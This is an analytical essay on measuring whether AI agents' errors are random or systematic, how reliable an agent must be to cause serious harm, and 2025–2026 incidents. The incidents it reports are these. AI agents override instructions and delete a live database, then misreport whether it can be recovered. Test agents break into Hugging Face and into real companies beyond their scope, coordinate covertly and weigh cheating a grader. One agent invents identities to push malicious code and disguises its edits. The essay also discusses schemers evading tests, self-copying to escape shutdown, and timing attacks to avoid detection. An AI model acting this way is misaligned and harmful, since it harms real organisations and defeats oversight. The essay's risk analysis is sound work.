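For software tasks, each attempt was scored by which of the project's automatic tests the agent's code passed. If a test passes with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a failed test would pass if the agent tried the task again. An error-incoherence of 30% means that 70% of the failures would recur.

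In summer 2025, the team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks were science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being shut down. The team collected at least 30 attempts at each task. For GPQA and MMLU, each model answered each question three times with each of ten sets of example questions, so the measured variance includes sensitivity to the examples as well as chance.

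### Errors vary more when reasoning is longer

The researchers sorted questions by how much reasoning each model used on average and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. On software repairs, it rose with the number of actions. They call this their most robust finding in their revised blog post, also titled *The Hot Mess of AI*. The pattern is somewhat less uniform than it looks, because they show only the sets of multiple-choice safety questions that had a noticeable trend.

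The researchers also asked the safety questions in open-ended form. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. Variation again tended to grow with reasoning length. In one multiple-choice question about being disconnected, which the researchers chose as an example because its variance was unusually high, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. This suggests that the model had no settled answer to that question, though what a model writes about shutdown is weak evidence of what it would do.

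Models reason for longer on harder questions, which complicates the main comparison. To control for this, the team divided the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The team found the same pattern in software repairs when it divided attempts by number of actions.

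This rules out the explanation that long reasoning is just a sign of a harder question, but it doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes a model's errors more random. A model that happens to start on an uncertain line of reasoning may both reason for longer and give a less predictable answer. Some questions may also have several wrong answers that seem plausible only after a long argument, in which case the pattern would come from the questions, not the models.

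A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* considers the finding trivial, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are variance, so variance's share of the error has to rise. But mistakes can also be consistent. GPT-5, for example, failed about a third of the tasks near its time horizon every time. If it had a 50% success rate on the third of tasks where its results were mixed, only one failure in six would have become a success on another attempt. Longer tasks could have produced mostly repeatable failures. In the "Hot Mess" paper's data they did not, so we learn something from the finding that we could not learn from the failure rate alone.

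### What happens as models get larger

To study the effect of model size, the researchers gave MMLU questions to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was lower on the easy questions, but on the hardest questions it was about the same or higher, a trend the researchers call noisy. As size increased, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. Results on GPQA were similar.

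They repeated the test with two other model families. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also tended to rise with model size in these families, except for Llama 3 on MMLU. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's summary gives these rises too much weight. In most of the experiments on size, coherence was unchanged or improved. For Gemma 3 on MMLU, error-incoherence fell in four of the five question groups and rose slightly in the hardest. He thinks the rises for Qwen3 look like noise.

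One of the paper's researchers replied that two of their three settings show a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. Those two are the 2023 survey and a toy model, so neither measures the errors of working language models. The language-model results are mixed, and the revised *The Hot Mess of AI* post calls the relationship inconsistent. These results still support the weaker claim that making a model larger does not reliably make its remaining errors more consistent.

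The Princeton results on τ-bench, the customer-service test, allow a rough check with newer models. Outcome consistency and accuracy together determine error-incoherence when each attempt simply succeeds or fails:

| Model | Accuracy | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.33 | 0.06 | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 26% |

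Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, bias² fell by almost four fifths and variance by less than a third. The better model's failures are therefore more random, which agrees with the theory, although about three quarters of them would still recur. These figures come from only 26 tasks with five attempts each, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

Part of this rise also follows from arithmetic. When results are pass or fail, error-incoherence can never exceed accuracy. If every task were equally hard, an agent that had just failed would succeed on a second attempt at its average rate. But failures are concentrated on the harder tasks, so second attempts succeed less often than that. Claude 3 Haiku's error-incoherence could not have exceeded 20.5% however erratic it was, while GPT-5.5's could have reached 79.5%.

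This limit does not explain the finding about length. The software agents generally failed more tests on tasks that took more actions, which lowers the highest error-incoherence score they could get, yet their scores rose.

### A small model trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele's team also tried to test directly whether a model learns to aim at the right target before it learns to pursue it reliably. They had a conventional program descend a mathematical function shaped like a four-dimensional bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others. The program started at random points and took small, fixed-length steps down the steepest slope. The researchers recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained small networks built like language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict each next step as a string of digits.

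They then started each network at 4,096 points and let it take 2,048 steps, each beginning where the last one ended. Bias measured how far the average finishing point was from the bottom of the bowl, and variance measured how scattered the finishing points were. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to follow it over many steps.

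RobertM replies that the small networks had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they were targeting some other point in the bowl. Every training example moves toward the bottom, so the experiment cannot show how a network with a different goal would behave. A commenter who partly defends the paper counts the result as some evidence that models learn the right target first, but considers how strong that evidence is an open question.

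Variance also has a different meaning in this experiment. The networks always output their most probable next digit, so a network started twice from the same point would follow the same path. The measured variance comes from differences between starting points. A completely repeatable network can therefore score as incoherent, which makes it hard to compare this result with those from repeated attempts at the same question. The experiment illustrates well how small errors can push a long series of steps off course, but it provides little evidence about whether a capable agent would acquire a wrong goal.

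### Averaging several attempts

Averaging many answers partly cancels random errors but not consistent ones. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaged the probabilities it gave the options, and compared averages of up to 32 answers. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same.

In the worked example, the model with scattered wrong answers has a bias² of 0.48 and a variance of 0.72. Averaging ten independent answers would cut the variance to 0.072. Total error would fall from 1.2 to about 0.55 and error-incoherence from 60% to 13%, so most of the remaining error would be consistent.

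Larger reasoning budgets made models more accurate, and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every leading model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that larger budgets allow more backtracking and correction. They counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" as a sign of this, but found no clear relationship between that count and error-incoherence on GPQA.

They warn that averaging is often impractical for agents, because an agent usually cannot undo its actions and start again. This limits repeating whole tasks, but an agent can still consult several copies of itself before it acts, as MAKER did for each move in the Towers of Hanoi. High error-incoherence therefore depends partly on how people run a model. A model that causes varied accidents when it works alone could behave much more consistently when its copies vote.

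### How a nearly perfect system can score as incoherent

The model in the last row of the worked example is right 29 times out of 30 and has an error-incoherence of 97%. RobertM gives a more extreme case, with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. He asks why such a score should reassure anyone that the system will not pursue goals against people's interests. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything, by contrast, counts as perfectly coherent.

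One of the researchers accepted the description of the broken model but thought the nearly perfect one would still be reassuring. If it pursued a goal that nobody had trained into it, he expected the goal to differ between copies and change over time, which would make it hard for the copies to work together towards one outcome.

The reply is reasonable about different copies, because error-incoherence compares separate attempts, but it is much weaker about change over time. A single agent could settle on a wrong aim by chance and then pursue it steadily for hours. If another copy settled on a different aim, the measure would show high variance even though each copy had been quite consistent. Agents' mistakes in practice often persist in this way, as the clustered errors in Rahman and colleagues' study suggest.

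Variation can also be deliberate. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably because an opponent could exploit a fixed pattern. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the measure could class such a player as incoherent no matter how well it played. This matters less for tasks with one right answer, like most of those in the paper, but it could matter a lot in a contest between an agent and the people trying to contain it.

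Another of the paper's researchers conceded in the same discussion that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt resemble one another. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* originally used "incoherence", and the conference listing still does, but the revised version uses "error-incoherence". The team also softened the blog post and clarified that the measure does not describe how consistently a model behaves when it succeeds.

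### Why a schemer would escape the measure

RobertM also accuses the researchers of assuming away schemers, systems that behave well during testing so they can pursue another goal later. One of them disagreed, replying that a schemer is a clear case of bias because it consistently brings about an outcome people do not want.

A schemer's errors would be systematic once it acted on its goal, but error-incoherence has been measured on tests where a schemer would have every reason to cooperate. If an agent with a hidden goal does its best on every test and makes only random mistakes, its error-incoherence will be high, like that of a well-meaning agent with the same abilities. The measure could detect the hidden goal only if researchers happened to test a situation in which the agent pursued it. High error-incoherence on ordinary benchmarks is therefore no evidence against scheming.

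High bias is equally poor evidence of a wrong goal. GPT-5's repeated failures on a third of METR's tasks near its horizon could mean that it did not know how to do them. A mistake in an answer key would also show up as bias, because the researchers assume that every key is correct.

The best argument for connecting the measure with goals comes from a defender of the paper in the same discussion. A system that was very good at reaching a wrong goal would usually know the best way to reach it, so it should fail in much the same way each time, while a confused system would have no such reason to be consistent. If capable systems mostly fail inconsistently, that is some evidence that they have not lost their good intentions while remaining competent. The commenter calls this "extremely weak evidence" about systems much more capable than today's.

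One of the researchers argued that measured trends in error predict the behaviour of very capable systems better than thought experiments do, because such trends have often held from small models to much larger ones. This is a good reason to take the measurements seriously, but the trends that have held concern how much error a model makes. The trend in how that error divides into bias and variance differs by task and model family, so there is not yet a stable pattern to extrapolate.

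### Accidents or a wrong goal

Hägele's team conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained into the system. Their data support this only for mistakes on long tasks that have a known right answer. On those tasks, the models of 2025 often failed differently from one attempt to the next, which gives some support to the sceptics' view that agents lose track of their task.

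But the paper gives its own reason for concern about wrong goals. The researchers divide bias further:

bias = failure to learn the training objective + error in the training objective itself

A more capable model should follow its training objective more closely and more consistently. Variance, and the bias that comes from failing to follow that objective, would then shrink towards zero. If developers have rewarded the wrong thing, the bias from that mistake would remain and come to dominate. The researchers believe their test tasks had no significant error of this kind, so their results cannot show how common it is elsewhere. They therefore want more research on reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

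Newer models hack rewards, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated on METR's tasks. An agent that cheats on a test is pursuing a goal, even if that goal is only to pass the test, and a more capable version might cheat more successfully. Sceptics therefore cannot treat random failures on clean benchmarks as typical of all agent failures.

A better test for a wrong goal would be to check what rare failures have in common. Suppose two agents each do something harmful in five runs out of 100. The first agent's failures all involve getting access to the same forbidden system. The second agent deletes a file, pays the wrong supplier, and makes three other unrelated mistakes. If each kind of harm counts as a separate wrong answer, error-incoherence is 95% for the first agent and 97% for the second. The measure barely distinguishes them, although someone who read the ten failures would see the difference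 at once.

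## How reliable an agent must be to do serious harm

People often make mistakes, and some still rob banks, run criminal gangs and overthrow governments. An agent with a wrong goal might likewise do something catastrophic despite its mistakes, though sceptics expect those mistakes to stop it first. How reliable it must be depends on the kind of harm, and especially on what happens after a failed attempt.

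### How fallible people do dependable work

Hospitals provide some of the best data on human error, because an observer can compare each dose a nurse gives with what the doctor ordered. In *Medication Errors Observed in 36 Health Care Facilities* (2002), Barker and colleagues did this for 3,216 doses in American hospitals and nursing homes. Staff got 19% of the doses wrong, most often by giving them at the wrong time. The researchers judged that 7% of the errors, or about one dose in 75, could have harmed the patient.

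Hospital patients recover despite medication errors because most of the errors do little damage and staff can often correct them. If any error ruined the whole treatment, as LeCun's formula assumes, treatment would almost always fail, because a patient who received ten doses a day for a week would have about a four in ten million chance of getting every dose correctly.

Staff also catch some errors before they reach the patient. In 1995, Bates and colleagues found that staff at two Boston hospitals intercepted 48% of potentially harmful errors in ordering drugs but none in giving them. A pharmacist and a nurse see most orders before anyone acts on them, but usually nobody checks the nurse's work before the patient gets the drug. An AI agent is in the nurse's position whenever it takes a step it cannot undo.

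People make mistakes in technical work too. METR's human testers failed many of its longer software tasks, and Ord reports that Claude Opus 4.5's hazard rate was similar overall to theirs.

Organisations get dependable results from error-prone people by having them check one another. Suppose a clerk gets 5% of payments wrong, and each of two checkers independently catches 80% of the mistakes. The share of wrong payments falls to 0.2%. But if both checkers rely on the same mistyped invoice, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and the second will add little.

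### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how far this method can go in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. He described error as "an essential part of the process" rather than an accident. He considered machines built from simple components, each of which gives the wrong output with a small fixed probability ε. In a long chain of such components, errors accumulate until the final output is no better than a coin toss.

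One remedy is to send three copies of each signal to a component that outputs whatever the majority says. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The voting component also fails with probability ε, so the chance that its output is wrong is

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With ε at 1%, a signal that starts with a 10% chance of being wrong has a 3.7% chance after one round of voting, 1.4% after two and 1.1% after three. The chance of error then settles at about 1.03%, however long the chain. If ε is above one in six, voting cannot correct errors as fast as they arise, and the signal decays into noise.

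Three copies cannot get the error rate below ε, because the last voting component can always fail. Von Neumann therefore sent each signal along a large bundle of lines and let the majority carry the message, with extra components that regularly restored agreement among the lines. Leverentz and Thomas explain in their 2018 presentation of his lectures that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero. The redundancy required can be very large. According to Gács (1986), reliable computing with unreliable components requires massive parallelism, and any stored information decays unless the system maintains it.

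A system can be reliable even when its individual components are very unreliable. On the oral-history site Web of Stories, a scientist who worked on this problem with von Neumann as a consultant recalls assuming units that were right only slightly more than half the time. For a majority vote to be right 99% of the time, it needs about 13,500 independent units if each is right 51% of the time, but only 13 if each is right 80% of the time.

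MAKER, the system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, applied the same principle to language models. But it is hard to get independent errors from copies of one model, because they share the same training and therefore many of the same false beliefs. If a model is wrong about 10% of decisions, and every copy makes the same mistake on a fifth of those, voting can't reduce the error rate below 2%. The share of errors that copies have in common varies greatly by task, from almost none on MAKER's individual moves to most of GPT-5.5's failures in the τ-bench customer-service test. An agent could use different models instead, but it would then have to trust systems that might not share its goal.

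### Succeeding once in many attempts

Redundancy makes each result more dependable. An agent that needs only one success can manage without dependable results if it can keep trying. Its chance of doing so is the pass@k measure, which for n independent attempts, each with a chance p of success, is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. A criminal might find such an agent useful even though an employer would consider it worthless.

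The calculation assumes that failure costs nothing. In practice, a failed attempt may lead someone to shut the agent down or close the weakness it was trying to exploit. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole effort. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- It succeeds, with probability p.
- It fails and ends the effort, with probability (1 − p)d.
- It fails without consequences, and the agent tries again.

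Failures without consequences only postpone the result. The chance that the agent succeeds before someone stops it is therefore

P(success comes first) = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance of success per attempt | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 5% | 84% | 51% | 10% |
| 30% | 98% | 90% | 46% |
| 60% | 99% | 97% | 75% |

For an agent that rarely succeeds, the risk of serious harm depends mainly on the ratio of p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, to d, the chance that it is caught. Raising d from 5% to 50% reduces the risk about as much as making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed. A mediocre agent that nobody is watching can therefore be more dangerous than a much better one under close supervision.

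Both formulas also assume that attempts are independent, which is often false for copies of the same model. Suppose an agent can always break into one company in 20 and can never break into the others. Its average success rate is 5%, but 50 attempts on the same company still give it only a 5% chance, because if the first attempt fails, the rest will too. If it tries 50 different companies, its chance of getting into at least one is 92%. Repeated attempts therefore help an agent that will accept any victim much more than one that needs a particular victim.

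For some plans, d is 100%. An agent that tries to deceive the only person who can approve a transfer may get just one chance, in which case its probability of success is p.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, has built a simulated company network that shows what partly reliable agents can achieve. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the steps are grouped into nine milestones, which let testers measure partial progress.

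AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an attack on a second simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

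An attacker with a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts and a 97% chance in ten. At a 60% success rate, the chance in five attempts is 99%. The ten runs averaged 22 steps and three were complete, so the seven incomplete runs must have averaged about 18 steps. In a real network, an intruder who got that far might already be able to do damage.

A small improvement in the success rate of each step greatly raises the chance of completing them all. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of completing them all would correspond to a 96.3% success rate per step, and a 60% chance to 98.4%. These per-step rates count a step as a success even if the agent made errors and repaired them, which it could do until it had used 100 million tokens.

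Ten attempts are too few to measure success rates precisely. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. A test this small can also miss a danger entirely, because an agent with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6's ten failures therefore do not show that it would fail every one of 50 or 100 attempts.

More attempts may cost very little. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's estimates that one 100-million-token attempt on its simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Fifty attempts would cost about $4,250, $2,300 and $60. Repetition helps only if the model has some chance of success, and the cheaper models could get stuck at the same step every time.

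AISI's simulation had no active defenders, and nothing happened if the agent did something that would normally set off an alarm. The test therefore measured p and set d to zero in the detection formula. Detection can stop even an agent that makes no mistakes. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who could end the attack, such an agent would finish unnoticed only 19% of the time. With a 1% chance per step, that figure would be 72%.

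### Near-perfect results without defenders

In December 2026, AISI published results on Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

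GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which suggests a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, and the model had to find its own route. This seriously weakens the argument that an agent would lose its way over a long attack.

The conditions still favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The network had automated protection but no security team, and no human or AI responded to intrusions, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

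A security team also has to respond in time. If it reads its alerts only on weekday mornings, an agent that needs 15 hours could start on Friday evening and finish before anyone looks. So d depends on how quickly people act as well as on how noticeable the agent's actions are.

Hacking suits today's agents unusually well because an agent can usually tell whether it has got into a system and can often try something else if it hasn't. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on AISI's six longest self-contained hacking tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. By contrast, Naam put the 80% horizon for research work at OpenAI at about 16 minutes. The two figures come from different models and very different tests, but they show why an agent's reliability at office work is a poor guide to its reliability at hacking.

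### Three kinds of harm

These results allow a rough sorting of harms by how much an agent must get right.

| Kind of harm | Example | What the agent must get right | Effect of greater reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that tolerates failed attempts | Breaking into any one of many poorly defended companies | One attempt, before someone stops it | More harm |
| Harm from one careless act | Deleting the only copy of a hospital's records | Nothing | Less harm |
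| Harm that needs a long unbroken plan | Gaining control of institutions over months while hiding from them | Nearly every step that it cannot repeat | Much more harm |

Most fraud and many cyberattacks can do harm even when some attempts fail, because an attacker who fails at one organisation can move to the next. The NCSC's annual report says that AI makes attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute, and at greater scale", as quoted in ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though some of the increase may come from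 victims looking harder for signs of AI.

Most such attacks are directed by a person, so they are less relevant to agents with goals of their own. But a misaligned agent could use the same methods to get money or computing power.

An agent needs only enough competence to be given access before it can cause **harm from one careless act**. If one job in a million ends in disaster, a million jobs have a 63% chance of at least one disaster, and ten million jobs are almost certain to produce one. Sceptics are right that unreliability in such cases leads to accidents and not to takeovers, but heavier use of agents could cancel out the benefit of a lower failure rate.

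**A long unbroken plan** is the only one of these that closely fits the classical risk argument, and it requires far more than ordinary human reliability. If a plan has 200 steps and the agent can't repeat any of them, it needs an error rate of 0.35% per step to have a 50% chance of success. Hospital staff made potentially harmful errors at a rate of about 1.3%, and at that rate the plan would succeed only 7% of the time. At their overall error rate of 19%, it would almost certainly fail.

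An agent that makes mistakes as often as a human could still do a great deal of harm, but it could not carry out a long secret plan that any single mistake would ruin. Human organisations carry out long projects because they can check their work, correct their mistakes and ask for more time. A misaligned agent would have to do the same without anyone noticing.

### Why a lasting seizure of power is harder

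Sceptics can accept all the results on hacking and still reasonably reply that a lasting seizure of power would require an agent to defeat people who learn from each attempt. As in the bullseye argument, the agent's chance of success would therefore not stay the same from one attempt to the next.

Defenders can lower an agent's chance of ever succeeding by learning from its failed attempts. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of success on its first attempt, and each failure lets defenders cut its chance on the next attempt by a tenth. Its chance of ever succeeding is then about 40%, however many times it tries. If each failure halves its chance instead, the figure is about 10%. If defenders learned nothing and there were no risk of a failure ending the effort, the agent would eventually be almost certain to succeed.

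Defenders can use AI systems too. An agent that easily breaks into today's networks may find itself heavily outnumbered by monitoring agents of similar ability, which also have help from the people who run the network. Whether it can do serious harm then depends on how well it performs against that opposition, which tests without defenders cannot measure.

Secrecy also makes von Neumann's method harder to use. An agent could reduce its errors by running many copies of itself, but each copy is another chance for somebody to notice. If each of 100 copies has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Copies that only discuss a decision may leave fewer traces in the outside world, but they still run on computers whose owners can record what they write.

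History gives some reason not to rely too heavily on these obstacles. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempts by soldiers or other insiders to overthrow a government, about half of which succeeded. The plotters were as fallible as anyone else, and their opponents could kill them for failing. But plotters tend to act when they expect to win, many already command troops, and the count leaves out plots that the authorities broke up early. Taking over a single state with most of its institutions intact is also a much smaller task than taking control from all of humanity.

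The sceptics' reply is weaker if an agent can break a takeover into parts that tolerate failure. An agent trying to steal money, for example, might make many attempts and need only one to succeed. If an agent copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, the developer could no longer end the effort by switching it off, which would lower d for everything the agent tried afterwards. A plan that looked too long to succeed at the start might then become a series of shorter efforts, each with room for mistakes.

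An agent's failures give people chances to detect it, but they are safer only if they notice the failures, work out the cause and stop the next attempt. Defenders also have to learn faster than agents improve, or each new model will start with as good a chance of succeeding as the last.

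## What error-prone agents did to real systems in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools. He told the agent to stop making changes, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not get the data back, but he recovered it with Replit's software. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate live databases from the ones agents use for development.

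The agent had built a working app, but it ignored an instruction and misjudged whether its mistake was reversible. Replit made the accident possible by letting the agent work directly on live data. Sceptics expect accidents like this one. Lemkin noticed the damage quickly, nothing got in the way of the repair, and Replit changed its product.

Several incidents in 2026 fit that description less well. Agents broke into other organisations' systems because it seemed to help with a task, and they kept going when their first attempts failed. They were also badly wrong about important facts.

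### The attack on Hugging Face

In OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

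The agents were highly competent hackers. OpenAI reports that they went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access on several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They divided the work by speciality, assigned owners to shared files and let other agents veto risky changes. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments that might help the others.

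But the agents could have cheated without the attack. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and submitting those flags would have earned them a perfect score. They held back because a paper about the benchmark had convinced them that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI used no such grader. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this nonexistent check worked, and the attack produced little that helped them.

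The agents also made many smaller mistakes. One agent, urged on by another, tried to force its own environment to restart and never came back. Another announced when the next wave of restarts would come, based on almost no evidence, and was wrong. A third proposed a high-stakes action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied.

Mistakes like these ended individual runs but did not stop the group, because other agents could continue from the lost agent's notes. The compounding formula hardly applies to hundreds of agents that share their results. However, the agents all made the same mistake about the grader, and having many of them did not correct it.

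The incident is weaker evidence of how agents cope with opposition. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack, probably because some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. One of these attributed its loss of access to maintenance or an overloaded service and decided to wait. The effort still continued without the original agents. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier ones had left on OpenAI's own systems and used it to regain administrator access there.

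Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. They warn that the model made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The main events are better supported because OpenAI's account agrees on them.

By that account, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took production credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Neither investigation estimates the cost of the damage. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research systems and remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of computing credits to analyse the records. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved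 somewhat cautiously.

People contributed a good deal to the incident. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible by the permitted route, and agents given impossible tasks did most of the early searching for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. But the agents' reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical.

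### Anthropic's three breaches

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six test runs. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

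Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. Its fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and in four runs it broke into that company's systems. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

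Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. The model was persistent, and after several failed attempts it found a way to open the account it needed to publish the package, but its judgement was poor. Early on, it noted that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. When strangers' computers began installing the package, it assumed they were a scripted part of the simulation and never reconsidered.

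In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the test.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That description is reasonable for Mythos 5, which might have stopped if it had understood where it was, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that its victim was real. All the breaches used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, so the models did not need exceptional hacking skill to do this damage.

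### AISI's test on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident that same month, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

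In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also left offers of collaboration for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

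The plan failed because a maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only inside an isolated environment. The agent had meanwhile used the Tor anonymity network to get past some restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project, and this set off AISI's alarm. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says the margin in several cases was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

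Human error also contributed, as some faulty prompts led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought it necessary.

### The Medicare portal

All of those agents were taking hacking tests. An OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 had a far more ordinary task, researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

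The agent found a flaw that let it run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or deleted anything. The agent mistakenly treated the server's access restrictions as one more obstacle to answering a research question. It ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models normally have, and the government's systems failed to detect it.

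This case is the most worrying of the four for ordinary users because nobody asked the agent to break into anything. It is also the least documented, since neither the agent's reasoning nor an independent investigation is public.

### How much damage, and how often

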